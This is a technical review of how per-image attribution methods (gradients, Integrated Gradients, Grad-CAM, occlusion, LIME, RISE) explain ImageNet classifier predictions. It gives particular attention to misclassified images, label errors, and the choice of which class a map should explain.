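# Evaluating Explanations of Single Predictions by ImageNet Classifiers, Right and Wrong

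## Image classifiers, ImageNet and per-image explanations

An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, whose answers depend on millions of numbers learned from example images. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a network labeled one photograph a goldfish and another a fireboat. Explanation methods for single predictions try to answer that question. Most of them produce an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, which gives each pixel or region of one image a score indicating how much it counted for or against a class.

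Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and two methods often give different maps for the same photograph, so it is important to be able to tell good maps from poor ones. This is harder when the classifier is wrong, because several common tests rely on its answer being right. Yet an explanation could be most valuable in those cases, since it might show which part of the picture caused the mistake.

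### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph reaches the network as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, or about 150,000 numbers. Researchers built most attribution methods for convolutional networks, which process this grid in layers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe the steps in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Each layer slides small learned filters across the output of the layer before it and sets negative responses to zero, an operation called ReLU. Some layers then keep only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. The result for each filter is a feature map, a grid that records where in the image the filter responded and how strongly. In the network they studied, second-layer filters responded to corners and colour edges, while filters in the fourth and fifth layers responded to dog faces,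 birds' legs and keyboards.

The last layers turn the feature maps into one raw score per class, the logit. A classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes has 1,000 logits. If $S_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ for image $x$, a final step called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c(x)=\frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000} e^{S_k(x)}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest logit, and it also has the highest probability.

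An explanation can target either a class's logit or its probability. The probability of "cow" rises when the logit for "cow" goes up, but also when the logits of other classes go down. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits to generate synthetic images typical of a class because they wanted evidence for that class alone. Many attribution methods also target the logit, though some target the probability.

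### The ImageNet validation set

The 1,000-class version of ImageNet comes from a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how it was built. The organisers collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each one contained the intended object. The list of classes has stayed the same since 2012. The dataset has about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers keep hidden. Most experiments on explanations therefore use the validation images. No class is a subcategory of another, but many are closely related, including 120 breeds of dog.

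Each image has exactly one label, called its labelled class. The workers voted on whether a given object was present but did not list everything else in the picture. A photograph labelled "pomeranian" may also contain a tennis ball, which has its own class. An image is misclassified if its predicted class differs from its labelled class. Because some labels are incomplete and others are wrong, a misclassified image does not always show a real error by the network.

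Annotators also drew a tight rectangular box around every instance of the labelled class in all 50,000 validation images, for a total of 64,058 boxes. Other objects got no box. If a classifier answers "tennis ball" for the photograph labelled "pomeranian", the dataset gives the location of the dog but not the ball. In *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), VGG-16, an older network used in many of these experiments, got 30.38% of its first guesses on the validation set wrong, which leaves roughly 15,000 photographs with no box for the predicted class. Later networks make fewer mistakes.

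### Attribution maps and the target class

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) define an attribution method as a function $E(m, x, c)$ that takes a network $m$, an image $x$ and a class $c$, and returns one number for each input value. For a colour image, one can average the three numbers at each pixel or take the largest in absolute value. Whoever makes the attribution map has to choose $c$, which is called the target class.

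When the classifier is right, choosing which class to explain is easy, because the predicted and labelled classes are the same. On a misclassified image they differ, and a map can address either the evidence for the predicted class or whatever evidence there was for the labelled one. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, show how maps for two classes can differ, using a photograph of sheep in which a standard network, ResNet-50, also detected a cow. Their map for "sheep" highlights the white sheep, and their map for "cow" highlights a black one. They suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep.

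Papers differ in which class they explain. On ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues explain the predicted class, while Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, explain the labelled class unless they note otherwise. The two choices give the same maps for correctly classified images and different maps for the rest, so an average over the whole validation set can combine answers to two different questions without making this clear.

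### Methods that use gradients

The oldest family asks how the logit responds to tiny changes in the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, $S_c(x)=w\cdot x+b$, in which the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

$$w=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x},\qquad M_{ij}=\max_{\text{channel}}\left|w_{ij,\text{channel}}\right|$$

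The plain gradient map $M$ gives each pixel its largest absolute gradient across the three colour channels. It measures sensitivity rather than contribution, so it may assign low values to a region that the logit depends on heavily, if a small change there barely changes the logit.

Gradient times input is a simple attempt at contribution. Each input value receives

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

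In a linear model, multiplying an input value by its gradient gives exactly what the value adds to the score. In a deep network, the product is a first-order estimate of the change from setting the value to zero, according to *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016). *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a drawback of the multiplication with a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as zero, the map can never highlight the ball, even when the classifier correctly names it.

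The plain gradient and gradient times input also fail where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods give $x$ no credit, although $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

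Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference image $x'$, usually all black, to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output for the target class. In the one-variable example with $x'=0$, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying by $x-x'=2$ gives $x$ a score of 1, the whole of the change. The scores always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over points on the line replaces the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are enough to approximate it within 5%. The scores also depend on the reference image, because the factor $x_i-x'_i$ gives any pixel identical to the reference a score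 of zero. With a black reference, the pixels of a black ball therefore still score zero.

SmoothGrad deals with another weakness, the speckled look of gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient at a single pixel could swing widely between two images that a person could not tell apart. They therefore average the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}M_c(x+\varepsilon_j),\qquad \varepsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

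Noise of 10 to 20% of the image's brightness range worked well, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little difference. The same averaging also works with other gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye, and they acknowledge that the speckle in the original maps might reflect how the network really works. If it does, removing it could make the maps less accurate.

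Two related methods change the rules for passing gradients backwards through the network. Guided backpropagation discards negative values at each ReLU, which gives crisp maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed in the forward pass. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same result as gradient times input for networks made of piecewise linear operations.

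Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues, uses gradients but stops at the last convolutional layer, where feature maps still have a spatial layout and already respond to parts of objects. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map in that layer. The method computes the gradient of the target class's logit with respect to every cell of $A^k$ and averages over the $Z$ cells, which gives each feature map a single weight:

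$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For VGG-16, a Grad-CAM map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software smoothly enlarges to cover the full image. Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative cells because those probably belong to other classes, and without this step the maps sometimes spread beyond the target object. As a result, the map contains no evidence against the target class. It also lacks fine detail, so it can locate a cat but not the stripes that distinguish a tiger cat from other cats. The target can be any class, including one that the network ranked low.

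Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the image into patches and mix information between them with learned "attention" weights. They have no convolutional feature maps of this kind, so methods made for them usually trace the attention weights through the layers, often in combination with gradients. Attention alone may mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that in an earlier type of language network, an input can influence the output by routes that bypass attention.

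### Methods that cover parts of the image

Methods in the other large family hide parts of the image, run the classifier again and record how the target class's score changes. They don't require gradients. The values that replace the hidden pixels are called the fill.

Occlusion is the most direct way to explain a single prediction. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability $P_c$ of the correct class $c$ at each position. If $x$ is the original image and $x^{(u)}$ is the image with the square at position $u$, the importance of $u$ is the drop $P_c(x)-P_c(x^{(u)})$. One of their photographs shows a pomeranian with a ball. The network still predicted "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible, the prediction changed to "tennis ball".

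A single square can miss cases where two regions matter together, or where either one would do. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, hides many regions at once. It first divides the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes random versions of the image with some superpixels greyed out, and describes each version by a list $z'$ of ones (kept) and zeros (grey). Finally it fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs $f(z)$ by minimising

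$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-w\cdot z'\big)^2,$$

where $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to versions close to the original. The fit allows only a limited number of non-zero weights, ten in one of their image examples, and those weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues are frank about the limits. If a classifier calls sepia photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can express the reason, and where the network is strongly non-linear even near the image, a linear fit may be unfaithful.

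RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, does without superpixels. It draws random 7 by 7 grids of zeros and ones, enlarges them into smooth masks, shifts each by a random amount and multiplies the image by it. The importance of pixel $i$ is a weighted average over $N$ masks $M^{(n)}$:

$$a_i=\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb E[M_i]}\sum_{n=1}^{N}P_c\big(x\odot M^{(n)}\big)\,M^{(n)}_i$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) interprets $a_i$ in this formula, apart from the smoothing, as the mean prediction over the masked images in which pixel $i$ stays visible. With too few masks this average is noisy, which is why some of the maps Petsiuk and colleagues show have background clutter.

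Fong and colleagues replace random masks with a search for the best one. Their Extremal Perturbation method fixes an area $a$, say 10% of the image, and looks for the smooth mask of that size which keeps the logit as high as possible when everything outside it is blurred:

$$m_a=\arg\max_{m:\ \text{area}(m)=a} S_c(m\otimes x)$$

Repeating this for several areas gives the smallest area at which the logit reaches a chosen threshold, which in the experiments was the logit of the untouched image. In one example, a region covering about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image, apparently because the blur removed some content that had been lowering the score.

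The methods differ a good deal in how much computation they need and how they represent missing content. The numerical settings below come from the papers that introduced each method, except those for occlusion and LIME, which come from the comparison by Petsiuk and colleagues.

| Method | What stands in for missing content | Access to the network's internals | Work for one map |
|---|---|---|---|
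| Plain gradient | nothing removed | yes | 1 backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | nothing removed, noise added | yes | about 50 backward passes |
| Integrated Gradients | black reference image | yes | 20–300 gradient computations |
| Grad-CAM | nothing removed | yes | 1 forward and 1 partial backward pass |
| Occlusion | grey square | no | about 440 runs (64-pixel square, 8-pixel steps) |
| LIME | grey superpixels | no | 1,000 runs |
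| RISE | pixels dimmed towards zero | no | 4,000 runs (VGG-16) or 8,000 (ResNet-50) |
| Extremal Perturbation | blur | yes | 1,600 optimisation steps |

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many disagreements between methods to choices about what counts as an absent feature, which reference image to use, which path to follow, which altered images to sample and which rule passes credit back through the layers. They conclude that every method makes such assumptions. Two maps of the same prediction can therefore differ without either being wrong, because they measure slightly different things.

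### Why a map is hard to check

A label shows whether a prediction was right, but no comparable record exists for explanations, because nobody knows independently which pixels the network used. Suppose a map for "car" highlights the road. The network may have learned to rely on roads, which is questionable but would make the map right, or the method may have failed. Sundararajan and colleagues report that none of the empirical tests they could think of distinguished between a fault in the network, a fault in the method and side effects of altering the image. Misclassified images make this harder. Unless the label is wrong, the network has done something unexpected, so a strange-looking map is no longer surprising.

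Sundararajan and colleagues turned instead to axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have. One is that two networks with identical outputs for every input should get identical maps. Axioms can rule out methods, but they have not settled which method is best. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other work has found counterexamples to the original claims that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind. They supply new sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods, though one has to accept those axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where intuition does not decide between two methods. The function is $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a reference of zero for both inputs and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller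 value, which sets the output. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, splits the credit equally. Under both methods the credits add up to the change in output, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either "somewhat subjective".

Maps can also be judged by different criteria. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which discusses language models, distinguishes faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning), plausibility (how convincing it is to people) and usefulness (how much it improves a person's performance on some task). Its hypothetical example, adapted to images, is a program that highlights a random patch of the object whenever the classifier is right and a random patch of empty background whenever it is wrong. People who see these maps soon learn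 to distrust answers whose maps highlight background, and they make better decisions. The maps are therefore useful, and those for correct answers are fairly plausible, but none is faithful, because the patches have nothing to do with what the network relied on.

A map can also be faithful but implausible. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, a faithful map highlights the grass, and many people would call that a bad explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing about the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. The map that places "cow" on a black sheep is plausible in this sense, since it makes the error easy to understand, but we need separate evidence to tell whether it is faithful.

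Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement or human-made reference answers, because both reflect what the model ought to have done. A method should also explain wrong predictions just as well as right ones. By that rule, a method that always outlines the labelled object deserves no credit when the network gave a different answer. They also argue that it is more helpful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model or kind of input than whether it is faithful at all, because every explanation simplifies and some counterexample will always exist.

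Researchers have developed several kinds of indirect test. Removal tests delete the pixels with the highest scores in the explanation map, or insert them into an empty image, and track the classifier's score for the target class. Some variants aim to keep the altered images natural, and others retrain the network on them. Localisation tests compare a map with a known location, such as an object's bounding box, one tile in a grid of photographs or a cue that the experimenters planted. Other tests scramble the network's weights or change the image slightly and check how the map responds. Contrastive tests examine the evidence that separates the predicted class from a named alternative. Experiments with people measure whether maps help them predict the classifier's answers or notice its mistakes.

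## What counts as a wrong prediction and a reasonable explanation of it

Some predictions counted as errors are not really wrong, because the image's label is wrong or incomplete. Suppose a photograph of an ox in front of a barn is labeled "ox". If a network predicts "barn" and the map for "barn" highlights the barn, neither the prediction nor the map is wrong. Evaluators therefore have to check which predictions were really errors before they judge explanations of them.

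### Wrong and incomplete labels

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch. Seven trained annotators drew a box around each object that stands out on first viewing and chose the classes that fit it, with suggestions from several AI models. Judged against the new labels, called ReImageNet, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that contain nothing from any ImageNet class. A third of all images have several valid labels.

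Some labels are plainly wrong, such as "pier" on a photograph of a suspension bridge and a cliff. Other mistakes are subtle. A snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" is a sidewinder, which looks almost the same to a non-expert, and the annotators confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Incomplete labels are more common than wrong ones. One image labelled "computer mouse" now has eight labels, including ones for a desk, a keyboard and a T-shirt. Volkov and colleagues explain that the original label usually came from the search query that found the photograph and often does not match the most prominent object.

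Correcting the labels hardly changes the accuracy of the best networks, but it changes which images count as errors. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an earlier relabelling of 625 classes. EVA-02, the most accurate network tested, scored 90.13% on the old labels and 90.04% on the new ones, but it was right under both on only 84.37% of the images. On nearly 6% of the images, it gave the old label although the annotators had rejected it, presumably because it had learned the dataset's labelling patterns in training. On a similar share, it was wrong by the old labels and right by the new ones, but this group includes images with no ImageNet object, for which Kisel and colleagues accepted any answer.

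Wrong labels are especially common among misclassified images, because a network that names the object correctly is marked wrong if the label is wrong. Guo (2026) measured this in *Hard or Mislabeled?* using ReImageNet, leaving out images whose annotators were unsure. Of the images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, 28% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Among the images that all 66 networks in one group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, so a researcher who tried to explain these failures would mostly be studying labelling errors. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object.

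The corrected labels are not final either. Guo found that ReImageNet and an older relabelling, ReaL, agree for only 86% of images on whether the original label is right. Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to recheck images where their labels differed from the AI model GPT-4o's answer, and in about half of these cases the annotators adopted its answer or added it to their own. The ReImageNet annotators are not wildlife experts, and they have not finished their last round of checks.

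### Kinds of error and where the evidence should lie

The most careful review of individual errors is *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022). They tested a large vision transformer, ViT-3B, on the 20,000 validation images for which experts had already listed several acceptable labels. Judged against those lists, the network made 676 apparent mistakes, and a panel of five reviewers examined each one. In one case they accepted "taxi" for a yellow car after identifying the city from a bridge in the background and looking up what its taxis look like. They decided that in 298 of the 676 cases the answer was correct or unclear, or the label was wrong, which left 378 mistakes. The title refers to a photograph of an unbaked bagel, labelled "dough", that a network classified as "bagel". Vasudevan and colleagues doubt that this should count as an error.

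They sorted the 378 mistakes into four kinds. The last column of the table is an inference from their definitions. It shows where a faithful map for the predicted class should put its weight if the network made the mistake for the reason the category implies.

| Kind of error | Share | Example | Where the evidence should lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained: two similar classes | 64.0% | wall clock called "sundial" | on the labelled object, largely on features that both classes share |
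| Fine-grained, with an object outside the 1,000 classes | 14.3% | chinchilla called "hamster" (label: "syringe") | on another object |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer | on the surroundings or on objects that usually accompany the class |
| Unusual example of its class | 7.9% | stove called "hamper" | on the labelled object, where it resembles the other class |

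The two fine-grained kinds together make up 78.3% of the mistakes. The panel rated 40.7% of all the mistakes as major, meaning a person who understood the class definitions would find them obviously wrong. In one of these, the classifier labeled pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle", and the pieces had roughly the right shape.

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, turned this scheme into a program and ran it on 962 networks. The program first accepts answers that fit an overlapping class or another object in the picture, such as the barn behind the ox. Missing labels of this sort explain up to 60% of apparent errors. The program then checks whether the predicted and true classes belong to the same one of 161 groups of similar classes. If they do not, it looks for a similar object outside the 1,000 classes, then checks the panel's list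 of unusual examples. Finally, it labels an error a spurious correlation if the predicted class often appears in photographs with a class that is present, as when a network answers "ski" for a person in a ski mask with no skis in view. Errors that match none of these categories are classed as unexplained failures. Because the program stops at the first match, each error gets the mildest explanation available.

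The program left 62 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes unexplained and agreed with the panel on 73.1% of the others. It did much worse on spurious correlations, the kind of error for which a map of the background would be most informative. Of the 52 errors the panel put in this category, the program put only 7 there, classed 22 as fine-grained, and left 23 unexplained.

The panel saw only the image, the labels and the prediction, and the program used only class lists and similar images, so neither method examined what the network used. The category of an error is therefore a hypothesis about its cause. If the map for "desktop computer" covers the monitor and mouse, it is consistent with the hypothesis. If it covers a bare wall, either the hypothesis or the map is wrong, and only a further test, such as hiding the wall, can help show which.

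Fine-grained errors are the most common kind and the hardest to explain with a map, because the evidence for both classes may lie in the same place. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026) gives an example from outside ImageNet, a network that identifies trees from photographs of their bark. On misclassified images, the maps for the true and predicted species highlighted the same patch of bark. Across all 88 errors, the average probability was 0.55 for the predicted species and 0.20 for the true one. *BarkNet-Lite* concludes that the network used the right part of the image but failed to distinguish the textures. That is plausible, but a map of locations cannot show which detail of the texture caused the error.

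Some spurious correlations also have no clear location in the image. Vasudevan and colleagues describe a hammer that ViT-3B classified as a shovel. The ten most similar training images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other hammer in the validation set was upright or outdoors. If the upright position caused the mistake, a faithful map could highlight the handle, the ground or both, but none of these would show a viewer that the position mattered.

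Networks appear to use context for many of their correct answers too, so weight on the background does not prove that something has gone wrong. When Volkov and colleagues cropped each image tightly around its largest object, the accuracy of EVA-02 fell from 91.4% to 80.6%, although cropping also changes the size of the object, which may account for part of the drop.

### Three questions about one mistake

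Suppose a network classifies the unbaked bagel as "bagel" and we accept the label "dough". There are three things to explain: why the score for "bagel" was high, why the score for "dough" was not higher, and why "bagel" scored higher than "dough". *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) points out that attribution methods typically explain the score of a single class, whereas for a misclassification it is often more natural to ask how two classes compare.

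An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. The image has three regions, A, B and C. Each region adds a fixed amount to each of the two logits, and nothing else contributes.

| Region | Adds to "bagel" | Adds to "dough" | Difference | Logits if the region is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | +2 | bagel 6, dough 7 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −1 | bagel 8, dough 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | bagel 4, dough 3 |
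| Total | 9 | 8 | +1 | |

The network scores "bagel" at 9 and "dough" at 8, so it wrongly predicts "bagel". Faithful maps for both classes peak at region C, which may be the pale, floury surface that any raw dough has. But C adds the same amount to both scores, so removing it leaves the prediction at "bagel". Removing region A, which might be the hole in the middle, changes the prediction to "dough". Someone who saw only the "bagel" map would probably blame C for the mistake.

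To explain why "bagel" beat "dough", a method has to divide up the difference between the two logits,

$$S_{\text{bagel}}(x)-S_{\text{dough}}(x),$$

as the column of differences does. *Contrastive Concept Importance* does this for visual concepts that it extracts from the network, and separates effects that two classes share from effects on one class only and effects that favour one class against the other. An earlier paper, *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020), adapted Grad-CAM to ask why a network chose one class rather than another. Whether such maps pass tests that ordinary ones fail is a matter for experiments on contrast.

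Comparing the two ordinary maps side by side doesn't show which class received more in total or by how much, because software usually rescales each map to its own maximum before displaying it. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) also found, in *CASE*, that many widely used methods give nearly identical maps whatever the class.

The question of why the network did not choose "dough" is the least clear of the three. It could mean what evidence there was for "dough", which the ordinary "dough" map shows, or what evidence there was against it. For evidence against a class, Selvaraju and colleagues proposed a version of Grad-CAM that reverses the sign of the gradients and so highlights regions whose removal should raise the class's score. In the bagel example this map would be blank, because no region lowers the "dough" logit. "Dough" scores lower only because A adds less to it than to "bagel", so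 the question is again a comparison of the two classes. If the score is low because the picture lacks something, such as a mixing bowl or a rolling pin, there are no pixels to highlight.

A test's result also depends on whether it tracks the logit, the probability or the final answer. Suppose the other 998 classes all have logits of zero, whichever regions are removed. The network then gives "bagel" a probability of 67%. Removing C cuts this to 5%, but "bagel" is still the top answer. Removing A cuts it only to 16%, but the answer becomes "dough". A test that measures the fall in probability would rank C as more important than A, even though only A can explain the error.

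In real networks, the effect of one region usually depends on what else is visible, and the fill can add evidence of its own. These complications make the contributions harder to measure, but the three questions are still different.

### Two standards for "reasonable"

An explanation of an error can be reasonable by two standards, faithfulness and plausibility. If a network classifies a hammer as a shovel because of the lawn behind it, a saliency map that highlights the lawn is faithful, even if it looks absurd. The map is plausible only if it helps a person understand how the mistake could have happened.

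For correct predictions, the two standards, faithfulness to the network and plausibility to people, often agree. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that when a network classifies an object from the object's own pixels, a faithful map highlights the object and so also looks sensible to people. The reasons behind wrong predictions are likely to be odder, so the choice of standard matters more for them. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) favors faithfulness.

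Plausible explanations can still help developers. A developer who sees what a chainsaw and a compass have in common may guess which other images the network will misclassify, but the guess is useful only if the network relied on that common feature. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a paper about judging written explanations, notes the concern that using plausibility as the criterion for a good explanation might encourage deception.

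The best-known claim about explanations of errors comes from Selvaraju and colleagues, who concluded in 2016 that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". They listed images that VGG-16 had misclassified and made maps for both the correct and the predicted class using Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by the crisp one from guided backpropagation. The published evidence is a figure with four photographs. In the short version of the paper, they say that for one photograph, labelled "volcano" but classified as "sandbar", the "sandbar" map highlights the foreground and the "volcano" map highlights the volcano. They also say that without the map, people would struggle to understand why VGG-16 classified another photograph as "syringe".

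There is little evidence on whether the claim meets the standard of faithfulness. Selvaraju and colleagues report no test in which they hid the highlighted parts of these four photographs to see whether the answer changed. They did compare their maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images from a different dataset, PASCAL. The average rank correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Guided Grad-CAM therefore agreed better with occlusion, though not closely, and the average does not separate right predictions from wrong ones. Tests that scramble a network's weights have since raised doubts about how much Guided Grad-CAM depends on what the network has learned.

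The claim is better supported on plausibility, since the four examples are easy to follow. But Selvaraju and colleagues selected and judged the examples themselves, and they do not say how many failures they looked at or how many had maps that made no sense. Their study of whether maps help people recognise the more reliable of two networks used only images that both networks had classified correctly. The figure shows only that some strange predictions have maps that look sensible. Finding out how common this is would require drawing failures at random. Later experiments have asked people to judge errors shown with explanations.

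Another demonstration in the same paper shows that a map can highlight the right object without explaining the mistake. Selvaraju and colleagues made changes too small to see to a photograph of a dog and a cat, until VGG-16 classified it as "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. Their Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" (the dog) and "tiger cat" each still highlighted the right animal, although the network now gave both classes a probability of practically zero. The researchers present this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust, and it does suggest that evidence for the animals survived inside the network. But these maps cannot explain why the network answered "airliner". That would require a map for "airliner", which might well look like nonsense to a person and still be faithful.

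A third case in the paper is stronger because Selvaraju and colleagues tested a cause they had inferred from the maps. They had retrained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, and it misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. This does not prove that each map was faithful, because better-balanced training data might have helped whatever the maps had shown.

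Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) offer a later example of the same kind in *POLY-CAM*. Their method, Poly-CAM, is a relative of Grad-CAM that combines several layers of the network to get sharper maps. They applied it to two errors by VGG-16, a compass classified as "chainsaw" and another image classified as "strawberry". When they hid everything outside the highlighted area, they could make out typical chainsaw features in the first picture and something like a strawberry in the second. They chose images in which the wrong class was neither similar to the right one nor present elsewhere in the picture. The resulting illustrations are clear, but they leave out the most common kinds of error. Viewers have also read the word "strawberry" before they look, which makes it easier to see a red blob as a strawberry.

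Englebert and colleagues call visual assessment the "golden standard" for comparing such maps and warn against replacing it with numerical scores, which have their own problems. This advice is risky for wrong predictions, because visual assessment can show whether a map makes sense to a person, but a map that faithfully shows the classifier's bad reason may not make sense.

### How evaluations leave mistakes out

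Many evaluations avoid these difficulties by testing only correct predictions. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) studied how sensitive seven attribution methods are to their settings, using 1,735 validation images that all four of its networks classified correctly. The least accurate network classified only 50.94% of the validation set correctly, so this requirement excluded at least 49% of the images. *BarkNet-Lite* likewise illustrates its maps with one correctly classified photograph per species, although it discusses errors separately.

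This choice is sensible because nobody has to decide which class to explain, and the original boxes show where the object is. Bansal and colleagues used such locations as one of their measures, reasoning that ImageNet photographs mostly centre on one object. Also, if two networks give the same correct answer, as in the study by Selvaraju and colleagues, any difference in how people rate the networks must come from the maps.

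With this filter, the results apply only to correct answers. A method that finds the most prominent object could do well on such images, since the object is usually what the network used, but it might be useless on misclassified images. The filter also does not guarantee clean data. As the figures for EVA-02 show, some "correct" predictions only match a wrong label. A map for such a prediction may highlight the wrong features for the object in the image, and an evaluation that relies on the label will treat the case as an ordinary correct prediction.

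ReImageNet has boxes for objects that the original annotators ignored, so researchers can often check whether a map for the predicted class falls on an object of that class. Vasudevan and colleagues also published 68 images on which at least three of four strong networks made major mistakes. The set is small, but its errors are far less open to dispute than those in an unfiltered list.

### Which class the score refers to

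Evaluations that include misclassified images require a choice of class, and that choice varies. *Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* describes two variants of its removal tests, one that follows the score of the labelled class and one that follows the score of the predicted class. Confusingly, it calls the first variant "target", a word that elsewhere means whichever class a map explains. The paper reports results for both variants, so readers can see whether the ranking of methods depends on the choice.

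The choice can distort a measure in ways that are easy to miss. One of the measures in that supplement, average drop, keeps only the highlighted part of the image and records how far the score falls, as a percentage of the original score. If $Y_i$ is the score for the chosen class on image $i$ and $O_i$ is the score after masking, then

$$\text{average drop}=\frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i}.$$

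If $Y_i$ for a predicted class falls from 0.90 to 0.45, the drop is 50%. If $Y_i$ for the labelled class of a misclassified image falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the drop is also 50%. A change of 0.01 in a class that the network scored near zero therefore counts as much as a change of 0.45 in a class that it predicted with confidence.

Two recent papers on explaining failures differ in which class they explain. *Less is More* (2025) explains the labelled class of misclassified images, to find the regions that support the right answer and, by contrast, those that led to the wrong one. *PhaseWin* (2026) explains the wrong class the network chose. Both use the term "failure attribution", and both evaluate maps by insertion, tracking the class they explain.

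In *PhaseWin*, a high insertion score means that the top-ranked regions are enough to reproduce the mistake, whereas in *Less is More* it means that they bring out the right answer, which the network did not give for the whole image. In *PhaseWin*, on ImageNet images misclassified by a version of CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, RISE scored 0.254 and the plain gradient 0.189, so RISE's top-ranked regions brought back the wrong answer more effectively.

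In the bagel example, a map for "bagel" ranks the regions C, A, B. Once C and A are visible, "bagel" leads by 8 to 6, and the network repeats its mistake. A map for "dough" ranks them C, B, A. Once C and B are visible, "dough" leads by 7 to 6, and the network is right. The second map does well partly because it ranks A, the region that caused the error, last. Both rankings are faithful to the network, but a method that produces one well may not produce the other well, and averaging the two scores would not measure anything in particular.

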